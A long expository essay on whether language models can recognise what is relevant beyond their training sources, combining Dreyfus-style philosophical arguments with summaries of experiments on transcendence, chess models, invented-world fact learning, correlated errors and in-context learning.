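Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The model imitated an expert who chose the best machine 60 percent of the time, but it didn't know which machine that was. Their paper shows six runs of twenty rounds, three in which the model took its own choices as evidence and three in which it treated them as interventions. In one of the first three, it played machine 3 in nineteen rounds, although machine 1 was the best. In another, it settled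 on machine 2. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines, and all three runs ended mostly on machine 1. Six runs are a small sample, but the mathematics behind the demonstration doesn't depend on them.

A judgment of relevance can go wrong in the same way. A model asked for the decisive fact in a file might name a broken wrist more or less by chance. In the text it learned from, a specialist who singled out the wrist usually had a reason, so the model may continue as though there were a reason and write one. This may be one source of the fluent justifications models give for conflicting answers.

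The effect is small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden cause. A haemoglobin result in the file would soon outweigh anything the model had inferred from its own words. Ortega and colleagues expect the most trouble when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect more, and new situations are often like that.

Better training can help, but it may require more than the written record. In the method that Ortega and colleagues propose, the model makes a choice, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then shows what the right choice would have been. A written record can't provide this correction, since it contains only what happened after the expert's own choices. Ortega and colleagues described learning to act correctly from such records as an open problem. Reinforcement learning is another option, because a model can learn from the effects of what it writes, though not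 from the mere fact of having written it.

### What can restore the missing context

The clinic is an extreme case, because real notes are full of indirect clues. Notes on a patient who looks pale may also mention tiredness or iron tablets. A model may also be able to look at a photograph, search other records or ask a nurse. *Event knowledge in large language models* reports that models trained on both images and text overcome reporting bias about visual facts better than text-only models do.

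Corielli works out how reliable such help has to be. A single signal changes the model's mind only if the signal's accuracy is higher than the probability the model gives to the wrong alternative. The clinic's model begins 70 percent sure that a pale patient isn't pale, so a nurse who reports paleness must be right more than 70 percent of the time to make it think otherwise. Bayes' rule gives these results:

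| Report that the patient looks pale | Probability that she is pale |
|---|---|
| No report | 30% |
| One nurse, right 60% of the time | 39% |
| One nurse, right 90% of the time | 79% |
| Two nurses judging independently, each right 65% of the time | 60% |

Neither nurse in the last row would be reliable enough alone, but together they are, so several weak clues can restore what no single clue could. The model must also have learned to treat the report as evidence, because a nurse's abbreviation that never appeared in training may contain the answer and still not affect the model's judgment.

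The best reply to the argument from missing information is that a model can request what is missing. A model trained on medical textbooks can identify paleness as a reason for a blood test. If the notes don't record whether a patient is pale, the model lacks an observation, but its judgment of what is relevant is still sound. A doctor with only the notes would miss the pale patients too. A fair comparison has to give the model and the doctor the same information or let both request more.

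But asking works only if the model knows what to ask about. If the doctors were responding to something they couldn't have named, such as the way a patient holds her head, no text would suggest the question. Ortega and colleagues point out that the hidden information may be an "unknown unknown". Photographs paired with diagnoses might still reveal the cue, but then the model wouldn't be learning it from text. So text does limit what the model can recognize as relevant, especially when experts use cues they can't describe.

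### Relevance for a being with something at stake

Even if the file contained every useful fact, Dreyfus would have expected a program to have trouble telling which ones matter. His argument draws on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people normally experience the world as a set of things to do and only occasionally as a set of facts to examine.

Early AI researchers hoped to capture relevance by storing facts about what things are for, such as that hammers are for hammering. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, repeats Heidegger's objection that such a label is another meaningless fact, and the program must still work out when to use it. He contrasts such a program with a person in a classroom who, without searching a list of facts about the room, ignores the chalk dust in the corners, attends to the marks on the blackboard, and feels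 drawn to open a window when the room gets too warm. Each time an action goes well or badly, the experience changes how later situations look to the person, who gets better at responding to what matters.

For a physical account of this, Dreyfus turned to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on rabbits. Freeman found that the patterns of activity in a rabbit's olfactory bulb depend on what a smell means to the rabbit, and that when the rabbit learns a new smell, all the other patterns shift too. Dreyfus thought this might be how brains respond directly to significance. But a computer model of such a brain would need something to be significant for it. His argument can be set out like this:

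1. People pick up what is relevant because situations matter to them.
2. Situations matter to them because of their bodies, needs, desires, pleasures, pains and culture.
3. A program has none of these unless someone gives it a detailed model of them, which nobody has a realistic chance of doing.
4. So a program can't pick up what is relevant in the way people do.

The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar point more bluntly in 1979 when he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lecture notes from Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* reproduce one of his examples. A dog frightened the pet rat that followed his friend around campus, the rat ran up the inside of her jeans, and she very sheepishly had to take them down in public to get it out. German has several words for "sheepish", and different words suggest that someone is simple,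 stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that only a translator who appreciated her embarrassment could choose the right one, and that appreciating embarrassment takes a sense of self that can be compromised.

If this was a prediction about what programs would be able to write, it has held up poorly. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, defends Haugeland but accepts that language models meet the kinds of challenges that programs of the 1970s failed. Lemelin argues that the models still don't understand anything, because understanding requires care and the capacity to take responsibility. Lemelin may be right, but a model without understanding in this sense could still choose the right German word and name the right fact in a patient's file.

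Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make the most systematic case. Relevance realization is their name for the way a living thing picks out what matters in a world that doesn't come with a list of its features. A paramecium and a porpoise both live in water, but the paramecium has to drill its way through something that behaves like syrup, while the porpoise has to deal with currents and drag. What counts as an important feature of water depends on the animal. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

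1. A feature of a situation is relevant to a being if it helps or hinders that being's goals.
2. Only a being that must keep making and repairing itself to stay alive has goals of its own.
3. Algorithms don't do this, and their purposes come from outside.
4. So nothing is relevant to an algorithm, and an algorithm can't realize relevance.

They add that nobody can list all the candidate features in advance, and that a program that tries to narrow them down by formal rules runs into a regress like the one Dreyfus described for contexts. They conclude that no algorithm can capture the whole process, although they accept that algorithms can mimic it superficially.

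The main argument is that if relevance depends on a goal and on how the situation affects that goal, one can work out what is relevant to somebody else's goal. The welding in the woman's file is relevant to what happens to her eye, and the radiographer can see this by knowing what would injure her. Jaeger and colleagues also attribute relevance realization to bacteria, which have goals in the researchers' sense but cannot assess an MRI referral. Having goals of one's own is therefore not enough for judgments of this kind, and the dispute is over whether it is necessary.

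Not all researchers who use the theory take it to rule out machines. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns relevance realization into computational principles for organizing large amounts of context. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the values of living things as "relevance filters", which spare them from examining every possible course of events. It also observes that language models avoid the same problem by going straight to the next few likely steps. A system can evidently have a filter without having values, though the filter might work only on familiar material.

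Some authors take hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods fluently, as a sign that the model lacks concern. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) applies Heidegger's philosophy to transformers and attributes the tendency to a lack of "existential grounding". Hallucination is hard to accept as evidence for the argument from concern, because Corielli derives confident error from missing information alone, using a source that produces only zeros and ones.

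### From recorded concerns to new cases

Most of this literature asks whether a machine could have a sense of relevance of its own. A language model borrows one, so the argument against it needs an extra step:

1. The model's sense of what matters comes from a record of other people's concerns.
2. In a new situation, the record contains no judgment to copy.
3. Extending recorded judgments to a new situation takes concerns of one's own.
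4. The model has no concerns of its own.
5. So in a new situation the model can't judge what is relevant, except by luck or because the situation resembles an old one.

Someone who sides with Yudkowsky can accept everything here except step 3. Dreyfus and Haugeland, who were writing about other kinds of program, don't argue for that step in this form. Jaeger and colleagues come closest when they write that algorithms can't identify or solve problems that their rules don't already contain, "explicitly or implicitly". But "implicitly" covers a lot. A model's knowledge of foundries, steel and magnets might implicitly contain the danger to the patient who once dressed castings. If so, the model may be able to find it.

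Dreyfus's own account makes step 3 harder to defend. He writes that people respond to a change in a familiar setting only if such changes have proved significant in the past, and that other situations attract their attention because they have been relevant before. He is explaining skill by experience. A model also has an enormous amount of experience, though it is second-hand, and his explanation covers new situations no better for people than for models.

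Dreyfus did discuss one kind of unexpected fact. Someone betting on a horse race can usually consider just the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. Occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Dreyfus says human bettors can recognize the importance of such facts when they come across them. He admits that this ability seems magical, but says it stops being mysterious once we see ourselves as embodied beings whose brains change as we learn our way around. It is not clear how having a body helps a bettor see that the allergy matters. Someone who has never had hay fever can work out that an allergic horse will breathe badly and therefore run slowly.

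A body helps more obviously when the danger has already begun. Some tattoo inks contain iron compounds, and in rare cases a tattoo heats up during an MRI scan. Before anyone had written about this, a patient could feel her skin burning and squeeze the alarm. She could tell from the pain that the tattoo mattered, even with no theory about ink. Pain responds to many harms that nobody has anticipated, while a temperature sensor could have raised the alarm only if an engineer had already thought to measure skin temperature.

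This is the best support for step 3, and it gives people a real advantage over a system that only reads, but only in finding out what matters after the harm has started. A radiographer reading the tattooed patient's file the day before could feel pain, but would still have had to infer the danger from facts about ink and radio waves, just as a model would.

### Inherited, stated and simulated concerns

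People also get most of their sense of relevance from others. Few radiographers have seen a steel splinter injure an eye in an MRI scanner. They ask about metal because a teacher told them to or because the question is on a form. If borrowed relevance were worthless, most professional training would be too. Dreyfus himself includes cultural background among the things a program would need.

A defender of Dreyfus could answer that a radiographer connects the rule with something she already cares about. She has eyes and knows what it would be like to lose one, so she can tell when the rule needs to be extended to a case its author never considered. That is plausible, though people also follow checklists without thinking about them. The fact that people inherit judgments of relevance shows that these judgments can work very well in the situations they came from, but it doesn't explain what allows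 anyone to extend them.

A goal stated in the prompt is a more direct substitute for concern. Suppose a user writes, "Find anything in this file that could lead to an injury in the scanner." A fact is then relevant if changing it would change the risk of injury. To find the foundry job, the model has to connect facts about castings, splinters and magnets, but it doesn't have to care about the patient. By Jaeger and colleagues' own account, a feature is relevant because of its effect on a goal, and here the user has supplied the goal.

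People never state their goals completely. Someone who wants to prevent an injury to a patient also doesn't want to terrify the patient or postpone an urgent scan for three months over a remote risk. *Realize What Matters* follows the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues in holding that goals alone are not enough, because what people learn by acting changes what they attend to next. A model gets some of this interaction if it can ask questions and see the answers, but none if it only reads a file once and replies.

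A model may also have the knowledge it needs and fail to use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested how far models apply their abilities to a given goal. Its measure accounts for each model's abilities, so a model doesn't score lower simply for lacking a skill. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not fully use their abilities.

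This could explain why a model can answer separate questions about castings, splinters and magnets but never mention the foundry. But the tests date from early 2025, and many stronger models have appeared since. The finding also doesn't show that the model fails because it lacks concern, since a tired radiographer can care about her patients and still not use everything she knows.

Perhaps a simulated agent could supply the concern instead. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no goals, but a prompt can describe a nurse who lies awake worrying about patients. People who worry tend to write down what could go wrong, so this simulated nurse might mention the foundry, which a bored one wouldn't.

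But this has the same limit as a prompt that asks for an experienced radiographer, because the model still has to work out what such a person would think of. The nurse's worry can even mislead the model in the way Ortega and colleagues describe. After writing "something about this patient bothers me" as the nurse, the model may take its own sentence as evidence that something is wrong and settle on the broken wrist, whereas a real nurse's unease may come from something she has seen.

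The stated goal weakens step 3 more than the other substitutes do, because it shows that at least some new judgments of relevance need only knowledge, a goal and the ability to connect them. Concern still matters where nobody can state the goal well enough in advance, or where people can discover a harm only after someone has suffered it.

### What each side predicts for a new situation

Evidence can bear on the dispute only if "new" has a definite meaning. A useful test case is one where the written record contains all the facts needed but no text that connects them. Suppose researchers write 200 case files of this kind, each with ten candidate facts of which one is decisive, so that random guessing would get about 20 right. They also check that the model knows each necessary fact when asked about it separately.

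If step 3 is right, the model should do well on files that resemble published cases and fall towards 20 as the resemblance disappears. Someone who sides with Yudkowsky should expect a good enough predictor to stay well above 20 even then, and to improve as it gets better at combining what it has learned. Kulveit's objection about limited resources still applies, so a low score from a weak model would not refute Yudkowsky's view.

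| New situation | Prediction if new cases require one's own concerns | Prediction if a good enough predictor can manage without them |
|---|---|---|
| The decisive fact is in the file and the prompt states the goal | The model names whatever mattered in similar old cases | The model finds the decisive fact |
| The goal depends on an unstated requirement | The model overlooks it unless writers often spell it out | The model infers it from how the goal works |
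| Someone adds a missing observation to a long file | Little changes, because the model doesn't see that the observation matters | The judgment improves sharply |
| The decisive cue is missing and no one has ever described it | The model fails | The model fails too, unless it can learn the cue from images or outcomes |

When a model overlooks a danger, researchers can test whether it lacked a fact or failed to pick it out as relevant. They can put the missing fact on page twelve of a forty-page file and try again. If the model now gives the right answer, it had only lacked the fact. If it still gives the wrong answer, but can explain the fact's importance when someone points to it, it has trouble selecting what matters.

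It is difficult to rule out that a test case resembles something in the model's training text. Dreyfus's example of the allergic horse has been in print for decades, so a model that picks out the goldenrod may have read about it. A good score also may not settle the philosophical disagreement, since Jaeger and colleagues could call any success mimicry. But mimicry that keeps working in new situations would be enough to answer whether a model can judge relevance better than its sources.

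If a file is so obscure that everybody misses the decisive fact, a model's failure on it has nothing to do with a lack of concern, so people have to read the same files under the same conditions. The result would most favour Dreyfus if people regularly found the decisive fact in unfamiliar cases, while a model that knew everything they know and had the same goal in its prompt regularly missed it.

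## Controlled experiments with models trained on known sources

Outsiders don't know exactly what text a commercial model was trained on, so when it picks out the right detail in a patient's file, they can rarely tell whether some writer had picked it out first. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a smaller model on sources whose abilities they have measured or invented. They then know how good the best source is and which questions none of the sources could answer.

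*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) began this line of work. It defines a model as transcending its sources when its average reward is higher than that of the best source. This is the least demanding of the three senses of exceeding. The reward is a score for each answer, such as 1 for naming the decisive fact in a file and 0 for naming anything else. If f̂ is the model, f₁ … fₖ are the sources and R is the average reward, the condition is R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ).

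### Why an average can't win but a vote can

Suppose that three radiographers find the decisive fact in 90, 70 and 50 percent of files, and that each wrote a third of the notes on every kind of case. A model that predicts these notes perfectly gives each possible answer the average of the three radiographers' probabilities, so it finds the decisive fact in 70 percent of files. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, such a model can't do better than its best source, because its reward is the average of its sources' rewards.

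Lowering the temperature can help a model pick out what is relevant more often than its sources do. In a hypothetical case with four symptoms, one is decisive. Each doctor whose notes the model learned from names the decisive symptom with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2. The model learns the same probabilities, so at temperature 1 it is right 40 percent of the time, like the doctors. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives the decisive symptom 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or about 57 percent. A temperature of 0.25 raises them to the fourth power before rescaling, which gives it about 84 percent.

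Low temperature works like a majority vote among the sources. Strictly speaking it is a plurality vote, since the decisive symptom wins here with only 40 percent. But the vote can also go wrong. Suppose instead that 60 percent of the doctors always name the same wrong symptom and the other 40 percent always name the decisive one:

| Temperature | Chance of the decisive symptom if errors are scattered | Chance if 60% of doctors share one wrong pick |
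|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

In the last column, the model ends up always wrong even though four in ten doctors are always right. Zhang and colleagues show that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats the best source if and only if the most popular answers do.

A model trained on a single source can be more accurate than that source. If a doctor usually gives the right answer but sometimes guesses at random, a model trained only on that doctor's notes can, at a low temperature, give the doctor's usual answer. A model trained on several specialists can also be more accurate than any of them. Suppose ten specialists each know a different field perfectly and guess among four answers everywhere else. On any question in these fields, their combined answers give the right answer a probability of (1 +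 9 × 0.25) / 10, or 32.5 percent, and each wrong answer 22.5 percent, so a model that learned these probabilities would choose the right answer at a low temperature.

Generating text at a low temperature amounts to taking a vote on each token, which can give a different result from a vote on complete judgments. Suppose 60 percent of doctors write that the problem is the patient's skin but split evenly over which of four marks matters, while 40 percent write that it is the foundry job. The model starts with the skin, because that is the more likely opening, and then names a mark that only 15 percent of doctors chose, even though the foundry job would have won a vote on complete answers.

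In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sharpened the probabilities of complete answers. With no further training, a base model then roughly matched the reasoning performance of one trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes did better. Some of the benefit of reinforcement learning may therefore come from concentrating probability on answers that were already likely under the base model. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) adds that accurate sharpening helps only if the base model is already reasonably good at the task. A majority vote likewise helps only if the voters tend to be right.

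### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where choosing a good move means noticing what matters on the board, such as a queen that can be trapped. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters, called ChessFormers, on games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. The training data contained each game only as a line of text listing the moves, without pictures of the board or an explanation of the rules.

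One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. To rate the models, the researchers had each play 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three strength levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The first model's gain is very large, since under the usual rating formula even a player rated 1450 can expect to score about 93 percent against a player rated 1000. At temperature 1, neither of these models clearly exceeded its sources. The third model didn't exceed its sources at any temperature.

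Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who also makes scattered mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 in this way. Stronger players would then be missing the same things, which a vote can't correct. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the players' choices became less varied as the rating limit went up. This fits the explanation, but there are only three data points, and the comparison leaves out most middle-game positions because almost all of them occur only once.

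The result is also more impressive because those positions are rare. After about fifteen moves, a game has usually reached a position that no player in the data had faced, so the data has no moves from that position to tally. The model has to predict what players would do there from what they did in similar positions, so it must have learned something about which similarities matter.

Most of the benefit came in a few positions. The researchers took 100 games that the model trained on the weakest players had played at the low temperature, and used Stockfish to compare each move with the moves it would have made at temperature 1. The low temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6 percent of the time at the low temperature, compared with 22.6 percent at temperature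 1. Relevance judgments in medicine probably follow a similar pattern, since most details in most files make no difference and a few oversights cause most of the harm.

The chess models beat the best single source only on average. A good move that wins the vote is one that many weak players would also have found, at least some of the time. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors in this way gives no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

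### An invented world with a hundred unreliable experts

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways a model can beat its sources: cancelling out their errors, following the right specialist, and combining what different specialists know. To test all three, they created a fictional world by taking the structure of a network of real facts and giving everything in it a made-up name, so that no model could have read about it before. This world had about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by about 54,500 facts such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about it, and the researchers trained a language model on the paragraphs.

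In the first experiment, each of 100 experts knew a random 20 percent of the facts. For each remaining fact, an expert believed a random falsehood of the right type, such as the wrong place of death. GPT-2, a small model, completed over 80 percent of the facts correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 percent.

A model can be four times as accurate as every one of its sources because about twenty of the hundred experts name the true place of death, while the other eighty give many different wrong answers. With only five experts, the chance that at least two of them know a given fact is about 26 percent, so often no answer is clearly the most common.

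The model's average was again higher than that of the best single source. With a hundred experts, at least one almost always knew the answer, so the model could reach this average without correctly answering any question that every source would get wrong.

### Blind spots that sources share

The experts in the invented world made their mistakes independently. Real experts often read the same textbooks and use the same checklists, so they are likely to overlook the same things.

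*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out what this does to a vote. Let p be the chance that each of N voters is right, and let ρ be the correlation between any two voters' being right. The variance of the share of voters who are right is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as voters join, and a majority of voters who are each slightly better than chance becomes almost always right. The variance never falls below 0.3 × p(1 − p) if ρ is 0.3, however many voters there are. By this measure, a hundred such voters are equivalent to 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3, independent ones, and a million are equivalent to hardly more.

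AI models often share their errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of language models acting as judges provides only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave fifteen models the same legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. A model that learns from the output of many other models may therefore have far fewer independent sources than it seems.

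In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training can filter out a shared error. Each mathematical problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the text, while in another all the errors on a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent.

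A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 percent when trained on random errors. When trained on a consistent false rule, it scored 48.8 percent, or 49.3 percent when the competing solutions were equally long, so it showed no preference for the truth. When the models wrote out their most likely solutions to new problems, 52.8 percent were right after training on random errors and 35.5 percent after training on a consistent rule. The contrast in probabilities also appeared in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

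The benefit against random errors is much smaller than in the invented world, partly because the text contained only one wrong solution per problem to compete with the right one. On this measure, models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference for correct solutions. Krestnikov also withdrew an earlier claim that the preference depends on how complicated the false rule is. In a different set of problems, models slightly favored the truth over one simple false rule (55.6 percent), and nobody knows why that rule was an exception.

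When more of the training solutions followed a false rule than the correct one, the model usually preferred the false rule. It preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent when 80 percent did. If every radiography school taught the same incomplete list of dangers, a model trained on the graduates' notes would probably learn that list, in which case it would not exceed its sources in any of the three senses.

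### Following the right specialist

A shared misconception does less damage if the people who hold it write less about the subject than the people who know better. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. It can work even at temperature 1 because it does not assume that every source writes equally often about every kind of case.

Suppose a radiographer finds the decisive fact in 90 percent of MRI files and 30 percent of files on skin diseases. A dermatologist does the reverse. If a test has equal numbers of both kinds of file, each of them averages 60 percent. How well the model does at temperature 1 depends on who wrote the text:

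| Share of the notes in each field written by its specialist | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 78% |

With two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0.

Here rₐ(x) is how well source a does on case x, g(a|x) is the share of the text about such cases that a wrote, and E is the average over the test cases. The condition requires sources to write more about the cases they are better at. It is necessary but not sufficient. If the radiographer were better than the dermatologist at everything and wrote most of the notes in both fields, the condition would hold, but a model at temperature 1 still couldn't beat the radiographer.

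To test this in the invented world, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 groups and gave each expert a different set of specialties. In some runs an expert knew only 1 percent of the facts. The model was almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Its accuracy fell when they wrote more about subjects they didn't understand. As in the voting experiment, the model beat the best single source on average, and for each fact at least one source could have supplied the answer.

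The written record only partly meets the condition. Radiographers write more about MRI safety than dermatologists do, but thousands of worried patients may write more about a harmless symptom than the few specialists who know it is harmless.

A model can do better than the writers it learned from by recognising which of them are reliable. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested this with simulated agents who wrote equations. Each of four operators had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, and the agent's name appeared before each equation. The model saw some agents use only three of the operators. The experiment tested whether it would expect an agent who had been right about those three to be right about the fourth.

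When two other agents had been right about all four operations, reliable agents formed a recognisable group, and the model predicted that the reliable newcomer would be right about the fourth operation too. In a second version, every operation still had an agent who was right about it, but no agent was right about more than two. The model then predicted that the reliable newcomer would be mostly wrong about the fourth operation. Its training data included the truth about every operation but gave it no way to connect the true answers with one another.

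Joshi and colleagues could also read both the true and the false answer from the network's internal activity, whichever one the model went on to give. This is a small, controlled example of a model representing an answer internally without giving it. They expect that a model can't generalise this way to a subject on which nobody in the training text told the truth. If they are right, recognising reliable writers won't help a model identify a danger that all of those writers missed.

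Developers can make selection easier by recording who wrote what. *REALM* (2026) trains a model while estimating each source's reliability from the source's identity alone, without anyone marking the answers as right or wrong. The method treats each answer as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess. A mistake that most sources share doesn't look like a random guess, so the method would have trouble detecting it.

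### Combining facts that no source held together

Recognizing the danger to the patient who once dressed castings takes several facts, and different people know them. Abreu and colleagues built a test of this kind, with questions that no single expert in their invented world could answer. One expert might know who wrote a film's screenplay, and another might know which award that writer received. Someone asked which award the film's screenwriter received needs both facts. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the answer is two links away from the film.

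Researchers trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They also trained it on 80,000 two-hop facts, which combine two single facts, so that it could learn how such questions work. Each of these lay entirely within one expert's knowledge. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly, and it correctly answered 34 percent of two-hop questions that crossed from one expert to another. Always naming the most common answer of the right kind, such as the most common award, would have scored about 20 percent.

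Abreu and colleagues use simplicity to explain why a model would combine facts rather than memorise the two-hop answers it has seen. Memorising 80,000 two-hop facts takes a table of 80,000 entries. A model that combines single facts needs only about 54,500 entries, plus a fixed amount of extra complexity for learning to look things up twice. If training favours the simpler solution, it should favour combining, which would also let the model answer new questions. Combining seems simpler here unless that extra complexity is large, yet the model answered only about a third of the new questions. The argument gives a reason to expect training to push a model towards combining facts, but it doesn't predict how far a real network will get.

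Rephrasing the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37 percent. Having the model write out the intermediate step, by naming the screenwriter before the award, raised it to over 60 percent. One of the experts could have answered the question that remained after that step.

This experiment shows the second sense of exceeding, in which a model is right where every source would fail. It is the best controlled evidence for that sense, but it doesn't test the hardest part of judging relevance, because the question mentions the screenwriter and the award and so identifies which facts to combine. Someone reading the foundry worker's file has to notice that the old job, the metal and the magnet are connected, without being asked a question like "What injury could an MRI scanner cause to someone who did the job called dressing castings?"

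Other studies disagree on how well models combine facts without writing out intermediate steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to existing models, including GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew from ordinary text. A fact that appears in many contexts may be easier to use than one a model has only just learned. If so, models would have more trouble using obscure facts, such as what dressing castings involves.

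*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a stricter test, using two-hop questions whose linking item, like the screenwriter above, had never been part of any two-hop example in training. A standard transformer trained to predict every token answered almost none of them. Two redesigned networks answered almost all of them when trained to predict only the answers. When such a network was trained to predict every token, its accuracy rose and then fell again, although it could still recall both facts. So ordinary prediction training can weaken a network's ability to combine facts without making it forget them.

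Large commercial models do considerably better than these results suggest. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Without writing out any steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions, and stronger models have appeared since. But nobody outside Google knows all the sources that Gemini learned from, so this result can't show that the model went beyond them.

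Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover what they call skill discovery. Their experiments therefore do not test the third sense of exceeding, in which a model finds a consideration that no source recorded. A later section describes attempts to do this with real scientific problems.

### How varied the training has to be

In the invented world, new questions had the same form as the training questions. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines when a model learns a general method that also works on tasks absent from its training.

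Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The model saw a series of examples, each consisting of eight numbers and a result. The result was the sum of the eight numbers, each multiplied by its weight, plus a little random noise. The model had to predict each result from the examples before it. A weight determines how much one of the eight numbers affects the result, so the model was estimating a very simple kind of relevance. It did this without any change to its parameters, an ability known as in-context learning.

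A model can do well in training in two ways. It can memorise all the lists of weights it has seen and use the examples to work out which one applies, or it can estimate the weights afresh from the examples using ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Memorising gives slightly better predictions on the training tasks, but it fails on a new task because the right list isn't among those memorised.

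When training included only a few dozen tasks, the models memorised them and did badly on new ones. They relied less on memory as the number of tasks grew, with a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training examples of the same tasks pushed the model towards memorising just below the threshold and towards the general method above it, where it solved new tasks about as well as possible. Doubling the number of weights from 8 to 16, and again to 32, roughly doubled the threshold each time, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

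The memoriser predicted the training data perfectly, and the models solved new tasks only because they fell short of perfect prediction. This bears unexpectedly on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Kulveit. Kulveit argued that a model with limited resources may never acquire an ability that perfect prediction requires, but here falling short left the models with a method that works more widely.

Every memorised list of weights would have been wrong for each new task, so the result is a form of exceeding in the second sense. But the prompt always included worked examples of the new task with correct results, which is like giving someone the files of fifteen foundry workers and saying what happened to each worker in the scanner. A model facing a situation nobody has written about would have no such examples.

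Researchers have since found similar thresholds in other settings. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu and Letey, 2024) derives one mathematically for a simplified network. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the threshold remains when the training tasks have their own structure, and that it doesn't depend on the test tasks.

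It is less clear whether the general method lasts. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The general method is simpler than a long list of memorised tasks, so a model may learn it first. With further training, the model can switch to memorising because it is more accurate on those tasks, and lose its ability to handle new ones. This takes longer when the tasks are more varied, and the time grows faster than the number of tasks.

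In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small models on random rules for which symbol follows which. They found evidence of two thresholds in the number of rules. Below the first, the models memorised the rules. Between the two, the models used a general method for a while and then went back to memorising. Above the second, they appeared to keep using the general method, apparently because there were too many rules for the network to store and retrieve reliably.

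Training on many tasks isn't enough for a model to do well on different ones if the training tasks are all alike. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) defined each task by ten weights, which they treated as a direction in space. They drew training tasks only from directions within a certain angle of a fixed line. When that angle was small, the models did well on new tasks from the same region and badly on tasks outside it. Once the angle reached about 120 degrees, the models did equally well in every direction, including those furthest from anything in training.

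An ideal statistician who believed that all tasks came from the training region could not have done this, because they would always choose the nearest direction inside the region. The models did better because they had not fully learned the limits of their training data. However, in ten dimensions, about 94 percent of all directions lie within 120 degrees of a line. With noisier examples, the training region had to extend to about 135 degrees, which leaves out less than 1 percent. The models therefore handled tasks quite unlike any they had seen only after training on nearly all other directions.

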